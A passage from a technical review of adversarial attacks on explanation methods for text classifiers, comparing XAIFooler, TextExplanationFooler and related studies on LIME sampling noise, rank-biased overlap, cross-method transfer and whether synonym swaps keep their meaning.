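| Gender-bias tweets | 11 words | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 words | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 230 words | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

Identical explanations would score 100%. The percentages are presumably values of rank-biased overlap, the measure that guides XAIFooler. Similarity rose with the number of samples and then levelled off. On IMDB, with fewer than 4,000 samples, slightly changing the number of samples noticeably changed the explanation.

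Burger and colleagues leave the source of the instability open, while *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes most of it to random sampling. Theory supports the sampling explanation. As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients for a text approach fixed values, so differences between runs shrink, as sampling noise would.

The percentages probably overstate the noise that a user of the default settings would see. The random error in a score falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so the difference between two independent runs with $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples has a typical size proportional to

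$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

A run with 1,000 samples and a run with 5,000 differ about 1.7 times as much as two runs with 5,000 each, and the averages in the table mix both kinds of comparison. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, avoids this mix by keeping the settings fixed. It repeats LIME with new samples each time and averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs.

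### Why long texts need more samples

When LIME draws how many distinct words to delete, every number has an equal chance, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* describes. For a text of 11 distinct words, about 455 of 5,000 samples lack just one word, so LIME sees the effect of deleting each word alone about 41 times. For a text of 230 distinct words, only about 22 samples lack just one word, and the chance that LIME ever deletes a particular word alone is less than one in ten. It has to work out that word's effect from texts in which many other words are missing too. (Real reviews repeat words, so a 230-word review has fewer than 230 distinct words.)

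A long text also tends to have many words with similar scores, and a small error is enough to reorder them. In tests on synthetic data with 5 and 10 features, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that rankings are more stable when the features' scores are further apart. Length can't be the only factor, though, since explanations of the symptom descriptions were slightly more stable than those of the much shorter tweets.

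Cancer registries have had the same problem with longer texts. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a convolutional network that reads pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 samples, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they estimated that repeatable results required at least about 50,000 samples, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. They switched to a gradient-based method, which took 50 minutes for 1,000 explanations, compared with roughly 80 hours for LIME.

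### How XAIFooler searches

Like other explanation attacks, XAIFooler looks for the altered text whose explanation is least similar to the original one. The altered text has to meet four conditions:

- The classifier gives it the same label as the original text $s$.
- Its similarity in meaning to $s$ is at least some threshold $\delta$.
- The number of replaced words is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the text's distinct words.
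- The $k$ most important words in the original explanation all appear in the new explanation too.

Burger and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for reviews, 3 for symptom descriptions and 2 for tweets. They give $\epsilon$ as 10% in the body of the paper but 20% in the appendix. The body also allows at least three swaps in short texts, and three swaps would change 27% of the words in an 11-word tweet.

XAIFooler's rules differ from those of Sinha and colleagues' ExplainFooler mainly in that XAIFooler can't replace the top $k$ words, so it has to change their ranks by replacing other words. ExplainFooler may replace any word except a stop word. If an attack replaces the most important word, that word can't appear in the new explanation, so the ranking changes even if its synonym takes the same place and score. Replacing such a word is also likely to flip the label.

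XAIFooler's search begins by setting aside stop words and the protected words and ranking the rest by leave-one-out effect, as ExplainFooler does. It starts with the most influential of the remaining words. Burger and colleagues describe this as giving priority to words of low importance, which is true only in the sense that the top $k$ words are off limits.

XAIFooler then goes down this ranking and tries replacements that pass part-of-speech and synonym filters like ExplainFooler's. It runs LIME on each altered text and keeps a replacement only if the new explanation is less similar to the original than any found so far. Unlike ExplainFooler, it therefore makes each new replacement in the text that has changed the explanation most so far.

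Both steps contribute to the result. On average across all models and data sets, random order with random replacements changed the ranks of the top words by 3.51. Greedy replacements raised this to 4.63, and adding the greedy order raised it to 6.11.

### Rank-biased overlap

A search of this kind depends heavily on its similarity measure, which decides which swaps survive. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word of two lists, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and gives each comparison less weight than the one before:

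$$\mathrm{RBO}(A, B) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words of list $A$, so the fraction is the share of their first $d$ words that the lists have in common. The result runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. A small $p$ puts almost all the weight on the top few words.

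Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give an example that is short enough to check by hand. A text about dogs contains the words "while i play tennis", and the attack changed "play" to "toy". With $p$ = 0.5, the top eight words compare as follows:

| Depth | Original list | New list | Share in common | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
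| 1 | dogs | tennis | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | balls | dogs | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | helpful | balls | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | fetching | love | 2/4 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 5 | love | fetching | 4/5 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | play | toy | 4/6 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 7 | tennis | helpful | 6/7 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 8 | wish | wish | 7/8 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.285. The weights of all depths beyond 8 add up to 0.004, and multiplying them by the last share, 7/8, and adding the result brings the total to 0.289, matching the published 28.9%. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out that without such a correction, two identical lists of $k$ words would score $1 - p^k$ instead of 1. The score of "tennis" rose from 0.04 to 3.04, so the change in this explanation is more than a reordering of near-ties.

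Burger and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to higher places and can compare lists with different words or lengths. The words differ because replacing a word in the text removes it from the explanation and usually adds another. Spearman and Kendall correlations need the same words in both lists, and they count an exchange at the bottom as heavily as one at the top. In a list of four words, exchanging either the first two or the last two gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. With $p$ = 0.5, rank-biased overlap (RBO) falls to 0.5 when the first two are exchanged but only to 0.96 when the last two are. L2 distance and the Jaccard index (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists) ignore order.

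RBO also helps a greedy search tell more candidates apart. Burger and colleagues shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times and compared only the top five. The Jaccard, Kendall and Spearman measures were zero for more than half of the shuffles, because the two top fives often had no features in common. RBO still distinguished between those shuffles.

One weakness of RBO is that it uses only the words' ranks, not their scores. Swapping the top two words always lowers RBO to exactly $p$, whether their scores were far apart or almost equal. Sampling noise can easily cause such a swap if the scores are close. Burger and colleagues used $p$ = 0.75 for reviews, 0.49 for symptoms and 0.32 for tweets, so the same swap would lower RBO much more for a tweet than for a review. RBO values from the three data sets are therefore not directly comparable.

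### XAIFooler against the noise

For the main experiment, Burger and colleagues used 4,500 LIME samples for reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for tweets. They compared XAIFooler with unchanged texts, random swaps, and two variants of their attack that use Sinha and colleagues' objectives (location of mass and L2 distance). The table gives the absolute change in rank of the top $k$ words. Since $k$ differs between data sets, only numbers in the same row are comparable.

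| Data and model | Noise only | Random swaps | Location of mass | L2 distance | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 4.92 | 5.90 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 10.43 |
| IMDB, BERT | 5.66 | 6.80 | 4.92 | 8.76 | 11.44 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 5.90 | 7.33 | 6.08 | 9.96 | 12.65 |
| Symptoms, DistilBERT | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.18 | 2.98 | 3.95 |
| Symptoms, BERT | 1.65 | 2.49 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
| Symptoms, RoBERTa | 3.09 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 4.99 | 6.11 |
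| Tweets, DistilBERT | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Tweets, BERT | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 1.99 | 2.10 |
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.56 |

On average, XAIFooler changed the ranks 128% more than sampling noise did. It also exceeded noise by 101% on a measure based on rank correlation (1 minus the Spearman correlation of the top words, with negative correlations set to zero). Still, rerunning LIME on the same text moved the top words almost half as far as XAIFooler did on film reviews, and a little over a quarter as far on tweets.

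The attack looks weaker when measured by top-k overlap. For DistilBERT on reviews, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five under noise alone, and 75% did under XAIFooler. The attack therefore pushed out an average of only 0.4 more words than noise did. Much of its effect came from reordering the top words or moving a displaced word far down the list.

The L2 variant was XAIFooler's closest competitor. On tweets with DistilBERT, it changed the ranks slightly more than XAIFooler and left fewer of the top two words in place (66% compared with 71%). But its tweets were less fluent, with a perplexity of 583, compared with 359 for XAIFooler and 167 for the original tweets. XAIFooler also doubled the perplexity of the reviews (from 33 to 67 for DistilBERT) and raised that of the symptom descriptions from 12 to between 39 and 49.

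In five of the nine rows, the location-of-mass attack changed the explanation less than rerunning LIME on an unchanged text did. Burger and colleagues explain that the balance point often moved a long way after only a few swaps, without much change in the ranks. But LIME also resamples when it explains an altered text, so the explanation should change at least as much as it does from noise alone. The noise baseline may come from runs with different numbers of samples, as in the first test, which would make it too high and understate XAIFooler's advantage.

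Selection has the opposite effect, because XAIFooler runs LIME once for every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest similarity. This favours candidates for which LIME happened to draw an unusual sample. Suppose that rerunning LIME on one text gives similarities that average 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 50 such runs would typically be about 0.71, even though the text is unchanged. The published algorithm returns the explanation selected during the search and does not rerun LIME on the final text. Some of the excess over noise may therefore be noise that the search selected, and we can't tell how much from the published figures.

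The attack is also slow because of the many LIME runs. It took 3 to 9 minutes per tweet or symptom description on one graphics card, depending on the model.

### "Joint pain" and the hate-speech posts

In Burger and colleagues' main example, a patient describes joint pain and a skin rash that "gets worse in the winter". XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint" fell from third to 11th place in the explanation, while the predicted diagnosis stayed at "peptic ulcers". That is an odd diagnosis for a rash, but the attack only has to preserve the prediction. A fall of eight places is well above the average noise for symptom descriptions, which was between 1.30 and 3.09.

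They also attacked 300 posts that a classifier had flagged as hate speech, to imitate a system that shows human moderators the reasons for its decisions. They report that XAIFooler often pushed the top word out of the top two while keeping the similarity in meaning above 0.9. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two, so at most 44% of the posts lost either word. They give no noise baseline for these posts. For the gender-bias tweets, which also had $k$ = 2, between 87% and 93% of the top words stayed in the top two under sampling noise alone.

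The one post printed in the paper shows a mechanism other than sampling noise that can change an explanation. The attack replaced "think" with "thinking", a word the post already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so after the swap a single feature covered two places in the text. This merger may account for some of the word's higher score. "Liberals" fell from first place to second.

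### Earlier results with few samples, and later tests

Sinha and colleagues ran LIME with only 500 samples. By the square-root rule, this makes the random error in a score about 3.2 times as large as with 5,000. Burger and colleagues argue that using so few samples made LIME look much less stable than it is. Their evidence is indirect, since their test started at 1,000 samples. But they considered 1,500 necessary for tweets of 11 words, and the items in AG News are several times as long.

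Heavy noise would also explain why, on AG News, random swaps changed LIME's explanations about as much as the attack did. If 500 samples are too few to fix the order of the less important words, the rank correlation will be low whichever candidate the attack selects. Sinha and colleagues' results for integrated gradients do not have this problem, because with a fixed baseline and number of steps the method gives the same scores every time it is run on the same text. Their LIME correlations probably reflect both noise and the new words. XAIFooler's results suggest that some of the drop in correlation would remain with more samples.

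Under a stricter test, an attack succeeds only if similarity falls below a level that noise rarely reaches. Burger, Walter and Le used thresholds of 30% to 60%, and avoided 70% because noise alone brings similarity close to that level on some data. They attacked DistilBERT on 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. With RBO at $p$ = 0.7, similarity fell below 50% for 29% of the tweets and 20% of the symptom descriptions. It fell below 30% for none of the tweets and 2% of the symptom descriptions.

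The same attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of texts when Burger, Walter and Le measured similarity with what they call Kendall's tau, which counts the places where two lists have different words. Moving one word up can shift every word below it by a place, so noise alone can produce a very low similarity. They attribute the near-perfect success rate to LIME's inherent instability. They left out film reviews, which would have needed about 125 days of continuous computing.

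The results also depend on the search method. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) replaced the greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. On 20 symptom descriptions, with RBO at $p$ = 0.5, it brought similarity below 30% for 45% of the texts, compared with 9% for the greedy search. This suggests that the greedy search misses many damaging swaps. However, the genetic algorithm added about 250% to the running time, and a search that runs LIME more often has more chances to find an unusual sample.

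LIME's explanations vary across repeated runs, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says the method remains popular partly because it is fast. More samples reduce the noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) points out that the extra time and energy add up for such a widely used method. An attack study could use much less computation by rerunning LIME several times on only the original and final texts, then checking whether the explanations differ more between the two texts than between runs on the same text. On tabular data, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* found that its stability estimates for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were slightly too few on one data set.

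## Does an attack on one explanation method work against another?

ExplainFooler and XAIFooler both need to run the explanation method they are trying to fool. An outsider often can't, because a company may show its moderators a list of important words without disclosing which method produced it. The threat is greater if a text altered to disturb one method also disturbs others. Cross-checking with another method would then offer less protection.

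Ivankay and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer by using their own attack, TextExplanationFooler (TEF), to alter texts for one model and explanation method, then trying those texts on others. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared how well five explanation methods resist attacks tailored to each.

### How TEF searches

TEF needs only the model's output scores for a text and the attribution that goes with them. The system may compute gradients to produce the attribution, but the attacker sees neither the gradients nor the design of the network. TEF can therefore attack any method that gives one number per word.

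Ivankay and colleagues define the attribution robustness of a text $s$ as

$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde s}\; d\big[A(\tilde s, F, l),\, A(s, F, l)\big], \qquad d = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PCC} + 1}{2},$$

where the maximum covers the permitted texts that keep the label and PCC is the Pearson correlation between the two attributions. Substituting $d$ gives $r = (1 + \mathrm{PCC})/2$ for the most damaging text. Robustness is 1 if no permitted change affects the pattern of the scores, 0.5 if the worst change leaves them uncorrelated, and 0 if it reverses them. The news item about Rumsfeld, with a correlation of −0.07 after the attack, has a robustness of at most 0.465.

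It is "at most" because nobody can check every permitted text. Choosing four words from a 45-word news item and one of 15 synonyms for each gives about 7.5 billion texts. TEF instead searches greedily:

1. Replace each word in turn with an all-zero vector, compute the attribution again, and record its distance from the original attribution. Rank the words by this distance, largest first.
2. Take the highest-ranked word not yet tried, skipping stop words, and look up its 15 nearest neighbours in a synonym embedding like ExplainFooler's.
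3. Discard neighbours that are stop words or a different part of speech, and any that change the label.
4. Compute an attribution for each remaining candidate. Keep the candidate furthest from the original attribution if it beats the best distance so far, and continue from the altered text.
5. Stop when the perturbation ratio (the share of words replaced) reaches its limit.

For the 45-word item, the ranking takes 45 attributions. If every word tried yields a swap, four swaps take at most 60 more, because the attack tries up to 15 synonyms per word. Ivankay and colleagues chose 15 as a compromise between the attack's strength and its running time.

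TEF puts first the words that most affect the explanation, whereas ExplainFooler and XAIFooler put first the words that most affect the model's output. TEF's ranking is closer to the attacker's goal. For IG, it favours words that already have large scores. Ivankay and colleagues use the all-zero vector both to replace words and as IG's baseline, so a replaced word no longer differs from its baseline and gets a score of exactly 0. Replacing a high-scoring word therefore changes the attribution a good deal even if all the other scores stay the same.

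Pearson correlation is also unaffected by changes in the scores' overall size, which the L2 objective wrongly counts as changes in the explanation. If a swap halves every score, the correlation remains 1, so the swap does not improve TEF's objective.

However, TEF is less strict than ExplainFooler about preserving meaning. ExplainFooler rejects a candidate if the whole text's sentence-encoder similarity to the original is too low. TEF has no such rule, and Ivankay and colleagues only measure this similarity afterwards.

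### Saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention as targets

They attacked three explanation methods, of which only IG has appeared so far. A saliency map takes the gradient of the label's score at the text itself and adds up its absolute values for each word:

$$A_i = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial X_{ji}}\right|$$

The index $j$ runs over the embedding dimensions of word $i$. Because of the absolute values, a saliency map can't show whether a word supports or opposes the label.

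Attention, the third method, requires no extra computation. A network with an attention layer already calculates a weight for each token, which it uses to mix the tokens' vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and many researchers read them as a measure of importance. Unlike the other two attributions, they are the same whichever label someone wants to explain.

Ivankay and colleagues experimented with six architectures. Three were small networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short runs of words; a recurrent network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word; and an LSTM with one attention layer. The other three were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained each architecture on five data sets, but they list no XLNet model for Yelp.

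| Data | Labels | Average length | Accuracy, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 2 | 22 words | 73.0% to 87.7% |
| AG News | 4 | 45 words | 89.7% to 94.2% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 5 | 159 words | 49.0% to 67.6% |
| IMDB | 2 | 270 words | 82.0% to 93.7% |
| Fake News (reliable or unreliable) | 2 | 919 words | 98.9% to 100.0% |

Saliency maps and IG work with all six architectures, and attention works with four. This gives 16 combinations of model and method for each data set except Yelp, which has 13. The random baseline used the same filters as TEF but picked the words and their synonyms at random.

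TEF lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions more than random swaps did for every data set, model and method. In one film review, it changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage". The correlation for IG fell to 0.18, but the model's confidence in "positive" stayed at 0.99, so a loss of confidence can't explain the change in attributions.

For saliency maps and IG, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others, but the transformers' attention weights seemed more stable than the explanations from the three small networks. Ivankay and colleagues plot these comparisons over perturbation ratios from 0 to 0.4 and state their conclusion about attention cautiously.

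Part of attention's stability could come from how it is measured. Suppose four tokens have attention weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and a swap changes them to 0.70, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, because one heavy token dominates it, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.2. A method that puts most of its weight on one token can therefore look stable by Pearson correlation even when the order of the other tokens reverses.

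### Attention in BERT's early and late layers

The BERT models had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head computes its own set of weights. Ivankay and colleagues attacked all 144 heads separately, replacing up to 20% of the words, because changes in different heads would partly cancel out in an average. If their main comparison averaged several heads, it would have made transformer attention look more stable than it was.

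Heads in later layers changed more than heads in earlier layers, while heads within the same layer were about equally robust. Ivankay and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but it is likely that each layer mixes information between tokens. A synonym changes only the vector at its own position at the first layer, but the vectors at every position may reflect the change by the last layer, so the weights have more ways to shift.

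For anyone who uses attention as an explanation, the choice of layer affects how easily an attacker can change the result. But attention weights from a stable early layer don't necessarily explain the label better. They may be stable because most of the computation that leads to the label happens in later layers.

### Does the choice of word or of synonym matter more?

TEF chooses the order in which to replace words and the synonym for each one, and Ivankay and colleagues randomised these choices one at a time. With a random word order but the best synonym at each step, the attack was only slightly weaker than full TEF. With TEF's word order but random synonyms, it was only slightly stronger than fully random swaps. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from choosing the best synonym. They show this for attention in the LSTM on AG News and for IG in the plain LSTM on MR.

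The order in which an attack changed words mattered less as the perturbation ratio rose, especially for short texts. This is presumably because the order makes little difference once an attack has changed most of the words it is allowed to change.

With XAIFooler, by contrast, the order in which words were tried for replacement contributed more than choosing the best replacement. XAIFooler can swap fewer words and can't change the most important ones, so it has fewer chances to make up for a poor starting point. Burger and colleagues also tested the order only in combination with the best replacements, so the two studies didn't isolate its effect in the same way.

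### Texts built for one method and tried on another

To test transfer, Ivankay and colleagues ran TEF against one combination of model and explanation method, then measured how much the same altered texts changed the attributions of another combination. The body of the paper plots three targets, all using IG on a small network.

| Target | Data | The attacks they transferred include |
|---|---|---|
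| IG on the LSTM with attention | IMDB | Saliency on the same network; attention in the same network; IG on the plain LSTM |
| IG on the CNN | AG News | Attention in BERT; IG on the plain LSTM |
| IG on the CNN | Yelp | Saliency on the same network; attention in BERT; IG on the LSTM with attention |

The transferred texts lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, in some cases by about 0.4 more at a perturbation ratio near 0.1. That ratio is four or five swaps in an average AG News item, 16 in a Yelp review and 27 in an IMDB review. An attacker can therefore do considerable damage without knowing the explanation method, although transferred attacks were much weaker than TEF run directly against the target.

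Transfer between saliency maps and IG is the least surprising, since both rely on the model's gradients. For the two-word review "dreadful, awful", the swap that reverses the IG scores also changes the saliency map from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The attack on IG transfers completely to saliency maps, but it only changes the ranking for Shapley values and LIME and hardly affects their scores.

The small networks, the CNN and both LSTMs, also start from the same pre-trained GloVe word vectors. If a synonym's vector is far from the original word's, the swap changes the input to all three by the same large amount. Transfer from BERT's attention to IG on the CNN is a harder test because the network, the word vectors and the explanation method all differ.

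TEF checks the label only on the model for which it builds the text, so another model may give the altered text a different label, and its explanation would then have good reason to change. Ivankay and colleagues describe no step that removes such texts from the results for transfer between networks. This problem doesn't arise when the network stays the same and only the explanation method changes, as with saliency and IG on the CNN, so those cases give the clearest evidence that an attack can carry over from one explanation method to another.

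All the plotted targets are small networks explained with integrated gradients (IG), so the plots can't establish that attacks transfer equally well to a transformer or in the other direction, from IG to attention. Ivankay and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

### Replacement lists prepared in advance

An attacker who knows the subject matter of the texts can attack without querying the target. Ivankay and colleagues split each test set in half and ran TEF on one half, for all their models and explanation methods. For every word that TEF replaced, they recorded the most common replacement and how often TEF made it. They then sorted these word pairs by frequency into a fixed list, which they call a "semi-universal attack policy".

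| Data | Most frequent replacements |
|---|---|
| AG News | reuters → goldman, said → avowed, new → nouvelle, ap → ha, oil → tar |
| IMDB | movie → cinematographic, film → cine, good → decent, great → whopping, bad → wicked |
| MR | movie → cinematographic, film → cinematographic, story → conte, good → decent, comedy → humorist |

To attack a new text, a program starts at the top of the list, replaces each listed word that occurs in the text, and stops when it reaches the maximum perturbation ratio. It doesn't need to run the model or the explanation method. On the other half of the test set, the lists lowered the correlation of IG attributions more than random swaps did. The published examples are the plain LSTM on AG News and IMDB, and the LSTM with attention on MR.

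Such a list can work because the same words keep coming up. A film review is likely to contain "movie" or "film", and one with a clear opinion is likely to contain "good", "great" or "bad". Many of the listed replacements are poor synonyms, and some would confuse readers. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues later criticised TEF for producing texts that read badly and ignore context, and used a language model to suggest replacements instead (*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, 2022).

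According to the paper's abstract, the lists require no knowledge of the attacked classifier or explanation method. An attacker can apply a list without that knowledge, but Ivankay and colleagues built theirs by querying models and methods that included the ones they tested. A stricter test would build the list without the target model and then measure how much of the effect remains. An attacker who uses only a list also can't check whether the model still gives the changed text the same label, because that would require running the model.

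### Five methods under one kind of attack

The transfer tests leave open which explanation method is hardest to fool. Yang and colleagues compared LIME and IG with three simpler methods:

- Leave-one-out scores a word by how far the label's probability falls when the word is erased.
- Vanilla gradient multiplies the gradient at the text by the word's embedding.
- Smooth gradient adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the vanilla gradient scores.

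The experiments used BERT and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) on SST-2 and IMDB, with 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words. The attack tries words in order of their effect on the label's probability. It takes replacements from OpenHowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units. "Writer", for example, has the units "human", "compile" and "literature", which it shares with words such as "poet" and "author". The search keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most without changing the label.

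The search measures how much the explanation has changed either by how many words have a different rank or by the overlap of the top $k$ words. It looks for the highest value, so the overlap formula as printed would favour candidates whose explanations have hardly changed. Presumably the search looked for a low overlap in practice.

The table gives the results after one replacement. In each cell, the first number is the Spearman correlation between the old and new attributions, and the second is the average number of the five most important words that stayed in the top five.

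| Explanation method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 / 3.87 | 0.92 / 4.23 | 0.81 / 4.02 | 0.90 / 4.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 3.45 | 0.91 / 4.07 | 0.79 / 3.99 | 0.88 / 4.21 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 / 3.14 | 0.84 / 3.48 | 0.77 / 3.89 | 0.86 / 4.11 |
| Smooth gradient | 0.55 / 2.92 | 0.82 / 3.29 | 0.77 / 3.85 | 0.86 / 4.08 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.48 / 2.83 | 0.79 / 3.23 | 0.75 / 3.78 | 0.85 / 3.72 |

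LIME was the most stable method in all four columns, followed by IG and then vanilla gradient. The differences between methods were much larger for some combinations of model and data than for others. For BERT on SST-2, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, while for the BiLSTM on the same data they ranged only from 0.75 to 0.81. For BERT on IMDB, LIME and IG were nearly equal.

Yang and colleagues' ranking doesn't quite support their conclusion that methods based on perturbing the text (LIME and leave-one-out) are more stable than those based on gradients, since IG uses gradients and did better than leave-one-out. Averaging could explain the differences among the gradient methods. Vanilla gradient uses the slope at a single point, which a small change in the text can alter sharply, while IG and smooth gradient average over many points.

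On SST-2, Yang and colleagues also counted how often an attack on BERT could push the explanation past a set threshold while replacing at most 20% of the words. The five methods ranked in the same order as before. Replacing OpenHowNet with WordNet, an English dictionary of synonyms, weakened the attack but did not change the overall order.

They also tried a random word order on BERT with SST-2. After one replacement, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.62 for vanilla gradient, from 0.71 to 0.80 for IG, and from 0.80 to 0.84 for LIME. After two replacements, the differences between the two word orders were smaller for all five methods. This agrees with TEF's results, where the order mattered less as the attack changed more words.

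The attack normally goes through the words in almost the same order as leave-one-out ranks them, starting with the highest-ranked, which could bias the comparison against leave-one-out. But leave-one-out still came third when the order was random, with a correlation of 0.76, so this bias did not determine its position.

Milder replacements in the attack on LIME don't explain why it came first, either. Four postgraduates rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. After one swap on SST-2 with BERT, the average ratings for all five methods were between 2.73 and 2.75.

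### What would a fair comparison need?

LIME's first place in the study by Yang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the results of Sinha and colleagues. With DistilBERT, Sinha and colleagues found nearly equal correlations for LIME and IG on SST-2, but a much lower correlation for LIME than for IG on AG News, though sampling noise probably lowered LIME's figures. Yang and colleagues don't report how many samples they used. The two studies also used different models, synonyms and search procedures, any of which could have affected the ranking.

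A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the attack from each method's own variation between runs. Suppose that LIME's attributions for an unchanged text have a correlation of 0.90 between runs and an attack lowers it to 0.75, while IG, which always gives the same scores for the same text, falls from 1.00 to 0.80. LIME ends up with the lower correlation, although the attack reduced it by less. Yang and colleagues report no such baseline, but noise would have lowered LIME's correlations, so it can't explain why they were higher than the other methods'. Smooth gradient, which is also random, had the same correlations on the BiLSTM as leave-one-out, which isn't, so smooth gradient might come out ahead of leave-one-out if noise were taken into account.

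The texts and the attacker's budget also have to match. One replacement changes 10% of a ten-word text but only 1% of a 100-word text, which may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found higher correlations on IMDB than on SST-2. They gave every method the same 500 texts and the same number of replacements. Ivankay and colleagues instead grouped texts by the share of words that TEF had replaced, so the same point on two methods' curves may come from different mixes of texts. The budget should also include the number of candidate replacements for each word, since ExplainFooler looks up 50 neighbours per word and TEF only 15. Even the same number of replacements can change the meaning by different amounts. *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, a doctoral thesis that builds on the TEF experiments, concludes that a definition of robustness should account for how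 much the text has changed.

Each method also needs an attack tuned to it. Yang and colleagues, for example, attacked explanations of the sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting". The attack on LIME changed "movie" to "special", the attack on vanilla gradient changed "fine" to "refined", and the attack on leave-one-out changed "fine" to "terrific". Testing all the methods on texts built to fool vanilla gradient would give the other methods an unfair advantage, because the attack would not have targeted their weaknesses.

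The measure of stability can also change the result. For LIME on BERT, one replacement changed the rank of 80% of the words on SST-2 and 85% on IMDB, which makes LIME look less stable on IMDB. Spearman correlation gives the opposite result (0.80 on SST-2 and 0.92 on IMDB) because most words on IMDB moved only a short way in the ranking. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) similarly found that conclusions about faithfulness, meaning how well explanations reflect a model's reasoning, varied substantially with the criterion.

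An experiment that met these conditions could also measure transfer. Researchers would build one set of altered texts against each explanation method, then run every method on every set, repeating the runs for methods that use random sampling. Yang and colleagues ran each of their five methods only on the texts built to fool it. Ivankay and colleagues ran some of the cross-tests for saliency maps, IG and attention, but neither study tested LIME on texts built against IG, or IG on texts built against LIME.

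## Do the altered texts keep their meaning, and do the measures count fairly?

A changed explanation shows instability only if the altered text still means the same as the original. If a swap changes the facts a classifier relies on, a good explanation should change too. TextExplanationFooler (TEF), the synonym-swapping attack by Ivankay and colleagues, often makes swaps of this kind. In the news item about a military base in Romania, replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton" puts a different politician in the story. On AG News, TEF's most frequent swap replaced "reuters", a news agency, with "goldman", apparently the bank. It made this swap about 146,000 times across all models and explanation methods. A classifier that separates business news from other news has good reason to treat the two words differently.

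A classifier can reach the same label from different evidence, so a changed explanation can be correct even when the label stays the same. Swaps like these occur because TEF looks up a word's 15 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. A surname has no synonyms, so its neighbours are likely to be other names.

### How many of the "synonyms" are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined attacks that try to change a classifier's label. Their results also matter for explanation attacks, which take replacements from the same kind of synonym embedding. They started with the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and collected 30 candidate replacements for each, either from the synonym embedding or by hiding the word and having BERT fill the gap. They then sorted the candidates using WordNet, the dictionary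 of synonyms. These are the average numbers per 30 candidates:

| Type of candidate | Synonym embedding | BERT filling the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 |

Even two words with nearly the same meaning are counted in the last row if WordNet doesn't list them as synonyms, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the word pairs in that row. The table therefore shows that closeness in a synonym embedding is weak evidence of synonymy, but it doesn't prove that 27 of every 30 candidates change the meaning.

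Taking replacements from WordNet doesn't solve the problem, because many words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", from the sense of pushing for something. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps made by an attack that uses WordNet and found that 75.4% used a synonym from the wrong sense and only 20.2% used one from the right sense.

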